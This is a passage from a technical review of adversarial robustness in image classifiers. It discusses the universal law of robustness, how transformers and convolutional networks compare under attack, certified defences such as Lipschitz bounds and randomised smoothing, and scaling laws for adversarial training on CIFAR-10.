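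That conclusion depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite published estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. At an effective dimension of 40, the ImageNet requirement falls to about $6\times10^8$ parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached.

| Data set | Choice of dimension | $d$ | Required parameters, $nd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
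| MNIST | Published estimates | about 10 | $6\times10^5$ |
| MNIST | Bubeck and Sellke | 15 to 150 | $10^6$ to $10^7$ |
| MNIST | All pixels | 784 | $5\times10^7$ |
| ImageNet | Published estimate | about 40 | $6\times10^8$ |
| ImageNet | Bubeck and Sellke | about 700 to 7,000 | $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ |
| ImageNet | All values in an image | 200,000 | $3\times10^{12}$ |

The figure of 40 dimensions could be too low, because data spread over a small sphere of radius $r$ behaves, for the purposes of isoperimetry, as if it had $d/r^2$ dimensions. A 40-dimensional sphere with a radius of about 0.14 would count as having 2,000 dimensions. Nobody has established the right radius for ImageNet, so the larger prediction is possible, but this argument doesn't show that it is likely.

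The constants are a further problem. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version with every constant written out, though without trying to make them small. In that version the lower limit is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}}$$

where $Q$ is at least about four times the number of parameters. Even with all 784 pixels counted, $c=1$ and the largest possible $\varepsilon$, this guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 on MNIST only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. Better constants would raise that number, but the predictions in the millions and billions come from setting the unknown constants to one, and the theorem doesn't supply that step.

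Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison highly speculative, and they list other mismatches. The theorem concerns training error and straight-line distance, while the experiment measured accuracy on new images and limited the change to each pixel separately. Mądry and colleagues also gave a simpler explanation for their own experiment. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images from one another, but a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary. This would require a larger network even if every label were correct. The MNIST result is good evidence that adversarial training needs capacity, but weak evidence that memorised noise is the reason.

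### What a large model still might not have

More parameters make a low Lipschitz constant possible but don't guarantee it, and a function that has one can still be useless as a classifier. Bubeck and Sellke construct an example that has a small bump at each training input, whose height equals the label, and is zero everywhere else. Random points in many dimensions are far apart, so the bumps don't overlap. The function has a low Lipschitz constant, fits every label and needs only $n(d+1)$ parameters, which shows that the law's estimate of $nd$ is nearly the best possible. But a new input will almost certainly miss every bump and get an output of zero.

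The law also doesn't predict which of the possible functions training will find. Peter describes a 2023 result by Bombari and others that compares two simplified kinds of network. In the first, called random features, training adjusts only the last layer, and the rest keep their random values. By the measure of sensitivity they used, these models are not robust at any size. The second kind approximates a very wide network whose parameters barely move during training, and some versions of it become robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$. So one design can be robust while another with the same number of parameters is not.

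The lower limit applies to nearly any design. Bubeck and Sellke's proof for neural networks allows any pattern of forward connections between layers, including ones that skip layers, and counts a weight only once even if a convolutional network reuses it in many places. The limit for a network with $D$ layers is $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, so adding layers without adding parameters lowers it, but this advantage almost disappears if the product of the layers' largest amplification factors stays moderate, as many training methods try to ensure. Setting most of the parameters to zero doesn't help either, because the count then depends mainly on the parameters that remain. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, gains the small network at most a factor logarithmic in the large one's size.

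A developer can avoid the limit by not fitting the noise. One way is to stop training once the error reaches the noise level, which Bubeck and Sellke say worked in a 2020 study by Rice, Wong and Kolter. Another is to build a low Lipschitz constant into the network, so that a small network fails to memorise the noisy labels. If noise means wrong labels, the model loses nothing useful by not fitting them. But Bubeck and Sellke suggest a broader reading, in which noise also includes the difficult part of the problem, the couple of percent of cases that a reasonably good MNIST model gets wrong. Then a small model could stay smooth only by not fitting some hard but correctly labelled cases, and the case for a larger model would be stronger.

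### Data without isoperimetry

Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their limit is $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$, because a smooth function's values needn't cluster as tightly around their average on arbitrary data. Under this bound, about $n$ parameters might be enough. Wu and colleagues say this fits the evidence that models with $10^6$ parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and models with $10^7$ to $10^8$ can robustly fit ImageNet. They therefore advise choosing a model with about as many parameters as examples, or slightly more.

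That advice goes further than the proof. A weaker lower limit shows that some kinds of data might need fewer parameters, but it doesn't show that photographs do. The two papers also use different standards for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke thought that ImageNet networks with up to $10^9$ parameters weren't robust yet, while Wu and colleagues count much smaller ones as successes. Even the best CIFAR-10 models of 2024 still failed on many attacked images, so the smaller estimate can't be the size needed for the robustness a security engineer would want.

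Wu and colleagues also proved a limit of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds however many parameters the model has. As more examples fill a bounded region with $d$ dimensions, neighbouring inputs end up about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and a function that fits their conflicting noisy labels has to change steeply between them. They conclude that too much data can hurt, and suggest discarding some or spreading it over extra dimensions. The limit hardly matters for the data sets above, since leaving out constants it is about 3 for MNIST with 10 effective dimensions and 1.5 for ImageNet with 40. It also concerns a model that memorises all its noisy labels, so it is a weak reason to discard good data.

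Peter relaxes other assumptions and keeps the original $\sqrt{nd/p}$ bound. His results cover inputs that cluster less tightly than isoperimetry requires, models with several outputs, and sequences in which each input depends on the one before.

### Classifiers and new inputs

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier because multiplying all the classifier's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decisions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. For a finite set of classifiers with mild conditions on the shape of their decision regions, they prove that when $p$ is at least $n$, a classifier that fits noisy labels has a stability of at most about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so high stability again takes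 about $nd$ parameters. For ordinary networks with continuously adjustable parameters, they prove a similar result for a stricter measure, the average gap between scores divided by the Lipschitz constant.

Von Berg and colleagues tested this with fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. To estimate stability, they attacked each image with larger and larger changes until the network's label for it changed. On CIFAR-10, the stability of the eight-layer fully connected networks rose with width and then levelled off. The convolutional networks showed a similar trend, as did MNIST networks whose units could only switch on or off.

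This somewhat supports the hope that size alone makes models more robust, since the researchers changed the width and kept the type of network the same. But the fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The stability measure is also an average, while an attacker would look for the images closest to a boundary. The experiment doesn't show a threshold at $nd$ either.

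Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain language models, which they describe as large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. That is doubtful for models trained on huge amounts of text. The Llama model mentioned earlier had about 150 training tokens per parameter. Peter reports that Wu and colleagues showed that fitting $n$ examples to $\varepsilon$ below the noise level takes at least about $n\varepsilon^2$ parameters. If each token counts as an example, a model like this can probably memorise only a small part of the noise, so the law puts little or no limit on its smoothness.

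The law's other gap is between training data and new data. A model could be hard to attack on its training images and easy to attack on everything else. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove part of it. If an attacker can move each input a distance $\rho$, and a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits the training data below the noise level by $\varepsilon$, then its loss under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

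$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.16$, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.09. The model has memorised noise in the training labels, which doesn't help it predict the noise in new labels. Making the model smoother (lowering $L$) while keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed increases the guaranteed gap, because the model then does better under attack on the memorised images.

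More and colleagues also derive limits on $L$. Across all smooth functions, they get the same $n^{1/d}$ as Wu and colleagues. Among functions with a low loss under attack, the limit also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. Neither limit depends directly on the number of parameters, and the paper reports no experiments, so it gives no reason to expect a larger model to be harder to attack on new inputs.

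## Network design compared at equal size

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ a lot in how easily they fail. The best-studied comparison is between vision transformers and convolutional networks, and early studies found transformers more robust. As Bai and colleagues recount, Shao and others reported that convolutions made networks easier to attack, and Bhojanapalli and others found that transformers handled corrupted and restyled photographs better if pretrained on very large datasets. The usual explanation was self-attention, which compares distant parts of an image and so might make a network depend less on any one small detail.

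In their matched comparison, Bai and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, against DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. They closed the gap under attack but not on unfamiliar images, and attributed the transformer's remaining advantage to self-attention. Later experiments suggest that it comes from other parts of the transformer's design.

### Transformers and convolutional networks under attack

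Without adversarial training, neither network withstood a serious attack. Bai and colleagues tested both on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. When the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of one brightness level, the transformer classified 22.1% of the images correctly and the convolutional network 17.8%. When it could change each pixel by up to 4 levels, accuracy fell to zero for both.

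The researchers then trained both networks adversarially against changes of up to 4 levels. The transformer learned almost nothing at first, because its usual strong augmentation and the attack together made the training images too hard. Phasing in the augmentation over the first ten passes through the data solved this, and the transformer was then about 8 points ahead under a 100-step attack. This lead disappeared when the researchers changed only the convolutional network's activation function.

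| Adversarially trained network | Activation | Accuracy, 100-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 40.32% | 35.50% |

An activation function is a simple operation that a network applies to each number passing between its layers. ReLU, the usual choice in convolutional networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, has a similar shape without the sharp corner. Both steps of adversarial training follow slopes, and a smooth function seems to make this easier.

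Changing the activation function was a change of architecture, since the function stays in the network after training, though Bai and colleagues describe it as giving the convolutional network the transformer's training recipe. It was also the only part of the transformer's setup that helped. The transformer's optimiser caused the collapse mentioned earlier, and its augmentation made training unstable. DeiT-S also did worse with the convolutional network's optimiser and light augmentation, dropping to 31.9% under the 100-step attack. Training both networks with the same recipe could therefore have favoured either family, depending on which recipe was used.

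The training recipe did explain the transformer's advantage against the patch attack mentioned earlier, which covers at most 10% of the image. When neither model was adversarially trained, the transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Bai and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's patch-mixing augmentation, which raised its accuracy to 49.1%. Adding random distortions to the training images raised it further to 52.4%.

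### Unfamiliar images and the credit given to self-attention

No change to the training recipe closed the gap on unfamiliar images. Bai and colleagues used three test sets. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that are hard to recognise, for example because of fog or an object in the way. ImageNet-C applies 75 common corruptions to images. Its score is the error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. Stylized-ImageNet removes the local texture of objects but keeps their shapes.

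| Network and recipe | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its own recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 to imitate the transformer DeiT-S, but it reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. DeiT-S reached 10.9% when trained to imitate a ResNet-50 that scored 4.5%. A hybrid with transformer blocks on top of a small convolutional network did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet but worse than the pure transformer. From these results, they concluded that self-attention was the key to the transformer's robustness.

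The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that something in the transformer's architecture helped. A transformer block contains more than self-attention, and the network around it also differs from a ResNet. The network cuts the image into large patches that don't overlap, its layers can use information from the whole image at once, and it has fewer activation layers and fewer normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to keep training stable.

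In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) added these features one at a time to convolutional networks without self-attention. They trained every network for 300 passes over the training data with DeiT's recipe and kept the computation per image close to DeiT-S's, about 4.6 billion FLOPs. More modern convolutional blocks improved ordinary accuracy but left most of the robustness gap. Large patches helped much more. When one network's first layer was changed to cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 10.6% to 17.0%, although its ordinary accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5%.

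Larger filters, which let each layer take in a larger area of the image, also improved robustness until the gain levelled off. They add little computation if each filter handles only one channel of the network's internal representation of the image. Removing activation layers also improved robustness, but only when the right ones were removed. In one design, keeping only the first of three activations in each block raised accuracy on sketches from 29.5% to 32.8%, while keeping only the second cut it to 21.8%.

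The best combination beat the transformer on all four of Wang and colleagues' test sets, which included drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Network | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Renditions accuracy | Sketches accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Best convolutional network | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |

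At equal computation, architecture therefore strongly affects robustness to unfamiliar images, but a network can gain this robustness without self-attention. The win over DeiT-S is less secure than the win over ResNet-50 for two reasons. Wang and colleagues judged each component on the same test sets they used for the final comparison, which probably inflates the combined network's scores slightly. They also left out ImageNet-A, where the transformer had scored almost twice as high as the best ResNet-50.

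In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) question whether a matched training recipe is fair. They argue that cutting DeiT's training to 100 passes made it underperform, and that someone choosing a network wants to know how each does at its best. Bai and colleagues had already partly answered this objection with a 300-pass run, in which DeiT-S still scored 15.1% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 11.9% for a convolutional network with twice its parameters and nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

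Pinto and colleagues compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional family that borrows many of the transformer's design choices, and found neither clearly more robust. They kept each network's own training recipe, so the comparison can help someone choose between the models, but it can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training.

Their most informative experiment tested whether networks rely on shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, and trained networks to tell the two pairs apart, which either half alone made possible. When they shuffled the photographs, accuracy stayed near 100% for almost every network. When they shuffled the digits, it fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Like the convolutional networks, the transformers had learned the digit, which was easier, and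 ignored the photograph, even though self-attention let them look at both.

The two families' scores also overlapped when Pinto and colleagues tested them on images of objects with misleading textures. ViT-L/16, a large transformer, classified 47.2% of these images by shape, while Swin-L, another large transformer, did so for 30.1%. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network the size of Swin-L, fell between them at 35.2%.

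### Design rules for adversarially trained networks

The effect of the activation function suggests that other small design choices might matter under attack. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested four such choices on ResNet-50 in *Robust Principles*. They kept the network at about 26 million parameters and used the same fast form of adversarial training throughout.

**Depth and width.** A ResNet consists of stages, and each stage is a stack of similar blocks. More blocks make a stage deeper, and more channels make it wider. For a network with $n$ stages, where stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks and $W_i$ channels, Peng and colleagues define

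$$\text{width-depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

"Robust Principles" measures a network's ratio of width to depth by dividing the number of channels in each stage by the number of blocks, then averaging over all stages except the last. It leaves out the last stage because shrinking that stage improves robustness. In a random sample of designs trained for the paper, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, so it is too wide and too shallow by this standard. The paper's modified ResNet-50 has 5, 8 and 13 blocks in its first three stages, with 36, 72 and 140 channels, which gives a ratio of 9.

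The first layers shrink the image before the main network processes it. Cutting the image into separate patches of 4 by 4 pixels, as some transformers do, raised accuracy under attack from 30.59% to 31.68%. Shrinking it more gradually with overlapping filters raised accuracy to 33.08%. Peng and colleagues found that patches did just as well as these filters when they overlapped as much as possible, so the improvement seems to come from the overlap.

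A **squeeze-and-excitation block** averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network, and uses the result to rescale each channel. The network's middle layer is narrower than its input by a factor $r$. Earlier work using only $r=16$ found that these blocks hurt robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues found that the blocks helped most when $r$ was small.

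**Smooth activations.** They replaced ReLU with SiLU, which is smooth like GELU. Versions with extra trainable parameters did no better.

The gains below are in percentage points of ImageNet accuracy under a ten-step attack that can change each pixel by 4 levels.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Gain when made alone | Gain when added in this order |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper and narrower | not reported separately | +3.28 |
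| Overlapping first layers, later shrinking | +2.49 | +1.03, together with the wider first layer |
| Wider first layer | +1.47 | included above |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, $r=4$ | +2.05 | +1.53 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +3.48 | +3.22 |

Together, the four changes raised accuracy from 30.59% to 39.65%. The changes to the first layers help much less once the network is deeper and narrower, so part of their benefit overlaps with that of the new shape. The smooth activation keeps nearly all of its gain in the deeper, narrower network and adds no parameters, which makes it the easiest of the four to recommend.

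On CIFAR-10, the squeeze-and-excitation blocks were the only change Peng and colleagues tested separately. The blocks raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.75 points with $r=4$ and lowered it by 0.94 with $r=64$. A smaller $r$ also means more parameters, so this comparison doesn't hold size quite fixed. All the changes together added between 0.3 and 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.5 to 9.2 on ImageNet with full adversarial training. The researchers chose their design rules by testing on ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to what the rules add on a new problem.

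The redesign's gains on CIFAR-10 also shrank as the network and its training data grew. With a million generated images added to the training data, the redesign improved a 37-million-parameter network by 3.45 points and a 267-million-parameter one by 1.31. With 50 million generated images, the larger network gained only 0.38 points. But a redesign can still make up for a large difference in size. With a million generated images, the redesigned small network scored 65.11%, slightly above the 65.02% of the unmodified network with seven times as many parameters.

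### Redesigning against enlarging

Peng and colleagues' ImageNet results nearly fill in the four-cell table that the opening section illustrated with invented numbers. The results are accuracies under AutoAttack after full adversarial training.

| | 26 million parameters | 104 to 127 million | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 34.96% | 42.00% | +7.04 |
| Redesigned | 44.14% | 48.94% | +4.80 |
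| Effect of design | +9.18 | +6.94 | |

Redesigning the small network improved its robustness more than making it nearly five times larger. Doing both helped most, but the combined gain was about 2 points less than the sum of the separate gains, whereas in the invented networks it was more than the sum. The large networks are not exactly equal in size, since the standard one has 127 million parameters and the redesigned one has 104 million. The redesigned network is the smaller of the two, so the size difference doesn't explain its lead.

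Computation is a bigger worry, because shrinking the image later makes the early layers process a larger one, which takes more computation but almost no extra parameters. Some of the gain at equal size may therefore come from extra computation per image. In an extreme example from Pinto and colleagues, two versions of a large transformer have almost the same number of parameters, but the one that cuts images into smaller patches needs 61 billion FLOPs per image and the other needs 15 billion. The version that needs less computation was less accurate and less robust than a much smaller transformer.

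The redesigned convolutional networks also scored higher than published transformers of the same size, by 44.14% to 41.78% at 26 million parameters and by 48.94% to 47.60% at 104 million. These small leads are weak evidence because Peng and colleagues took the transformer figures from other papers, which used different training recipes. Under their own fast training recipe, a small Swin transformer reached only 18.49% against the ten-step attack, and ConvNeXt-T, which has no self-attention, reached only 10.51%. ConvNeXt-T reached 41.60% under AutoAttack in a published result with a recipe made for it. The fast recipe therefore seems to have caused both low scores, and Swin's result is not good evidence of a weakness in self-attention.

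A design that helps with unfamiliar images may not be the best one under attack. Wang and colleagues made networks more robust to sketches and corrupted images by cutting the image into large separate patches and removing activation layers. In Peng and colleagues' experiments under attack, overlapping filters did better than separate patches, and cutting the activations per block from three to one lowered accuracy to between 22% and 28%, depending on which one remained. The experiments differ in training and patch size, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a developer with a fixed number of parameters should decide which kind of failure matters more before adopting either design.

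All of the matched comparisons use networks that are tiny by current standards, so the earlier caution about small networks applies here too. Two designs that are equally robust at 25 million parameters may not be equally robust at 25 billion.

### Which parts of an image a network relies on

Another approach compares the kind of information each design uses. A photograph consists of coarse patterns, such as broad shapes and gradual shading, and fine ones, such as texture and edges. Coarse patterns hold most of a natural image's energy. Random noise spreads its energy evenly, and many attacks also put relatively more into fine detail, so both drown out the fine patterns first. A network that relies on coarse patterns should therefore be harder to disturb.

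Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), turns this into a score. Luo splits each image into eight bands from coarse to fine, shows the network all 256 combinations of bands, and calculates how much each band contributes on average to recognising the right class. The score gives each band 0.75 times the weight of the next coarser one. Luo found no correlation between a network's parameter count and its use of coarse patterns. Three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-T) formed a cluster that relied on coarse patterns more than most convolutional networks did, though EfficientNet, a convolutional network, came close.

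This is weak evidence about architecture. The networks were ready-made, so size, training recipe and design all varied together, and the scores came from 200 images. Luo chose the weight of 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with measured robustness. The thesis is also inconsistent on whether parameter count matters, with a yes in the relevant chart's caption and a no in the text. The thesis is recent, but the comparison comes from *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024).

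Luo also found that untrained networks had no bias toward coarse patterns, whatever their design. When Luo trained three convolutional networks on data with more and more wrong labels, the bias weakened even though their architecture stayed the same. If training can change the score this much, a cluster of differently trained transformers may be where it is because of training rather than architecture. Luo acknowledges that coarse patterns aren't safe either, because attackers can target them directly.

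### Designs that come with a guarantee

Testing can prove that a network fails under attack but not that it is safe, because someone may later find a better attack, as happened with most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested. Some designs avoid this problem with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the network's answer.

The simplest proof uses the Lipschitz constant. Suppose it is $L$ for each class score. An attacker who moves the image a distance $r$ can lower the top score by at most $Lr$ and raise the runner-up by at most $Lr$. If the top score leads by a margin $m$, the answer can't change as long as $2Lr$ is less than $m$, so the safe radius is

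$$R=\frac{m}{2L}$$

Suppose a network with $L=1$ gives a CIFAR-10 photograph a score of 2.1 for cat and 1.5 for dog. The margin is 0.6, so the radius is 0.3. The photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so the guarantee covers a change of 76 brightness levels to one of them, or of about 1.4 levels to all of them. It doesn't cover the standard CIFAR-10 attack, which can change every number by 8 levels, moving the image a distance of 1.74. Covering that attack would take a margin of about 3.5.

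$L$ is hard to determine. Multiplying the largest amplification factors of all the layers gives an upper limit, but it can be far too high. Luo explains that the true constant lies between this product and the steepest slope found on actual images. In a network of ten layers that can each double a difference, the product is 1,024, so a margin of 0.6 guarantees a radius of only 0.0003. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore build layers that can't amplify differences, for instance by restricting each layer's weights to a matrix that rotates its input without stretching it. Standard self-attention, however, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope has no upper limit unless the designer limits the inputs or changes the operation.

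A layer that can't stretch its input can't move two similar images farther apart. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are 0.5 apart, their safe radii can't add up to more than 0.5 in any network that classifies both correctly. The formula for the radius doesn't contain the number of parameters, so a larger network has a larger radius only if it has wider margins without a higher $L$. The law of robustness is one reason to think that this could take many parameters when the labels are noisy.

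Researchers summarise such guarantees as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a safe radius of at least a stated size. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while a test with a particular attack gives an upper limit. If a network has a certified accuracy of 55% and the best known attack of the same size reduces its accuracy to 65%, its robust accuracy is between 55% and 65%. A better attack could lower the upper limit, but not below 55%.

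### Buying a guarantee with computation

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without restricting the network's design. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. Moving the image a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of copies by $r$, but most of the shifted cloud still overlaps with the original one. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls to

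$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives a safe radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.32. The calculation does not depend on the network's internals, so it works equally well for a transformer, a convolutional network or a design that nobody has analysed.

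This method requires extra computation every time the network answers. Running every possible noisy copy is impossible, so $p$ has to be estimated from a sample, and a larger sample allows a stronger claim. The next table shows the best possible case, in which every sampled copy gets the same label, with $\sigma=0.25$ and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies per image | Share $p$ is at least | Safe radius |
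|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 1.09 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation enlarges the radius by less than the one before, and even a million copies don't bring it to 1.74, the size of the standard CIFAR-10 attack. More noise would enlarge the radius, but it also hides the object, so the network makes more mistakes. A Lipschitz-bounded network gives its guarantee with certainty in a single run, but its design is restricted.

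Either kind of guarantee rules out harmful changes within the radius, so an attacker can't find one there with any amount of computation. The guarantee applies only within that radius, using the proof's measure of distance. For larger changes, such as fog or a sticker, the developer still has to rely on tests.

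## How far more computation takes adversarial training in image recognition

The guarantees described above don't cover image changes as large as those in the standard CIFAR-10 attack. The networks that withstand this attack best rely on adversarial training instead, and researchers can test their robustness but not prove it. More computation makes adversarial training work better, but each further gain takes far more computation than the last. According to the most detailed study of the question, current methods would level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation. Part of the remaining 10% is due to a fault in the test.

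### The benchmark and its record

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack's four attacks, which can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further, the ranking uses the lower figure. An ordinary network in the table gets 94.78% of the unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones.

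Most of the rise from Mądry and colleagues' 44% to 71% in 2023 came by October 2020, when the RobustBench record was 65.87%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% in 2024, and their network still ranked first in April 2026. The lack of progress since then doesn't prove that the method has reached its limit, because researchers may have moved on to other problems.

Some of the rise since 2018 came without larger networks or more data. Mądry and colleagues' entry is a WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer ResNet. A 2022 entry with the same architecture and no extra training data reaches 58.04%, so changes to the training recipe account for about 14 of the 30 points, though some of that gain may come from longer training.

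The second entry in the table shows why the ranking can't rely on AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse takes a finished network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Adding it to the record network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the extra operation lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original 73.71%. The same happened to the two other networks that use MeanSparse in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables. Athalye and colleagues found a more severe version of this problem in 2018.

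### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To find one for adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so each step of training added new data. The fitted law is

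$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. $E'$ is a floor that neither can lower. The loss itself mixes two things, errors on ordinary images and changes in the network's answer under attack.

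The quality of the images affects the last two terms. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance $F$, which compares the statistics of synthetic images with those of real ones and is 0 for a perfect match. Their seven generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. In the law,

$$E'=E\,(1+F)^{0.16},\qquad B'=B\,(1+F)^{-0.28}$$

with $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$ and $\beta=0.23$. Putting numbers in shows what poor images do.

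| Image quality $F$ | Floor $E'$ | Loss removed by going from 10 million to 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1.65 (best generator) | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Poor images raise the error floor and make additional images less useful. Entries on RobustBench fit this pattern. A 2021 network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 63.38% accuracy under attack, while a 2023 network of the same architecture reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better generator. Real photographs are not essential, since one of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks was trained only on synthetic images and reached 71.7%.

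The law predicted the loss well on images from two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. It underestimates the loss of small networks trained on very large amounts of data, and the researchers excluded those runs.

### Splitting a budget between network and data

The training budget roughly fixes the product of $N$ and $D$, so doubling the network means halving the number of images. The best split is the one at which a 1% larger network and 1% more images would lower the loss equally, or

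$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Solving this for a training budget of $C$ FLOPs gives

$$N^{*}\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^{*}\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half. With a hundred times as much computation, a developer should make the network about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as many images. When Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler law to each generator separately, the generator with the worst images had exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data. If only poor images are available, it makes sense to use more of the computation for a larger network.

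A network half the recommended size, trained for longer, takes only about 10% more computation to train and half as much to classify each image. A company that expects to classify billions of images should probably use the smaller network.

The researchers calculate the budget as

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,ND$$

which is easy to misread. The usual rule for language models is $6ND$, so it looks as if attacks made training 1,300 times as expensive. In fact, the increase per iteration is only the ninefold one mentioned earlier. An ordinary iteration takes the equivalent of three forward passes through the network and an adversarial one takes 27. Ten attack steps account for 20 of these, because each step takes one pass forwards and one backwards.

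Most of the remaining difference comes from convolution. In the language-model rule, $D$ is the number of tokens, and the model uses each parameter once per token. Here $D$ is the number of images, and a convolutional network applies the same filter at many positions in each image. Dividing 7,822 by 9 and then by 6 gives about 145, the average number of times these networks use each parameter per image.

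### Redesign, a better split and more computation

According to this law, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the law to choose a network for the same amount of training computation. Their network had less than a third of the parameters, trained on over three times as many images, and beat the record by almost a point. They also matched the old record with 20% less training computation. The table compares these results with the redesign by Peng and colleagues, whose design rules are in the previous section.

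| Network | Change from the 2023 record | Parameters | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 267 million | 70.69% | |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | architecture | about 267 million | 71.07% | +0.38 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | same computation, split differently | 79 million | 71.59% | +0.90 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | more computation | 366 million | 73.71% | +3.02 |

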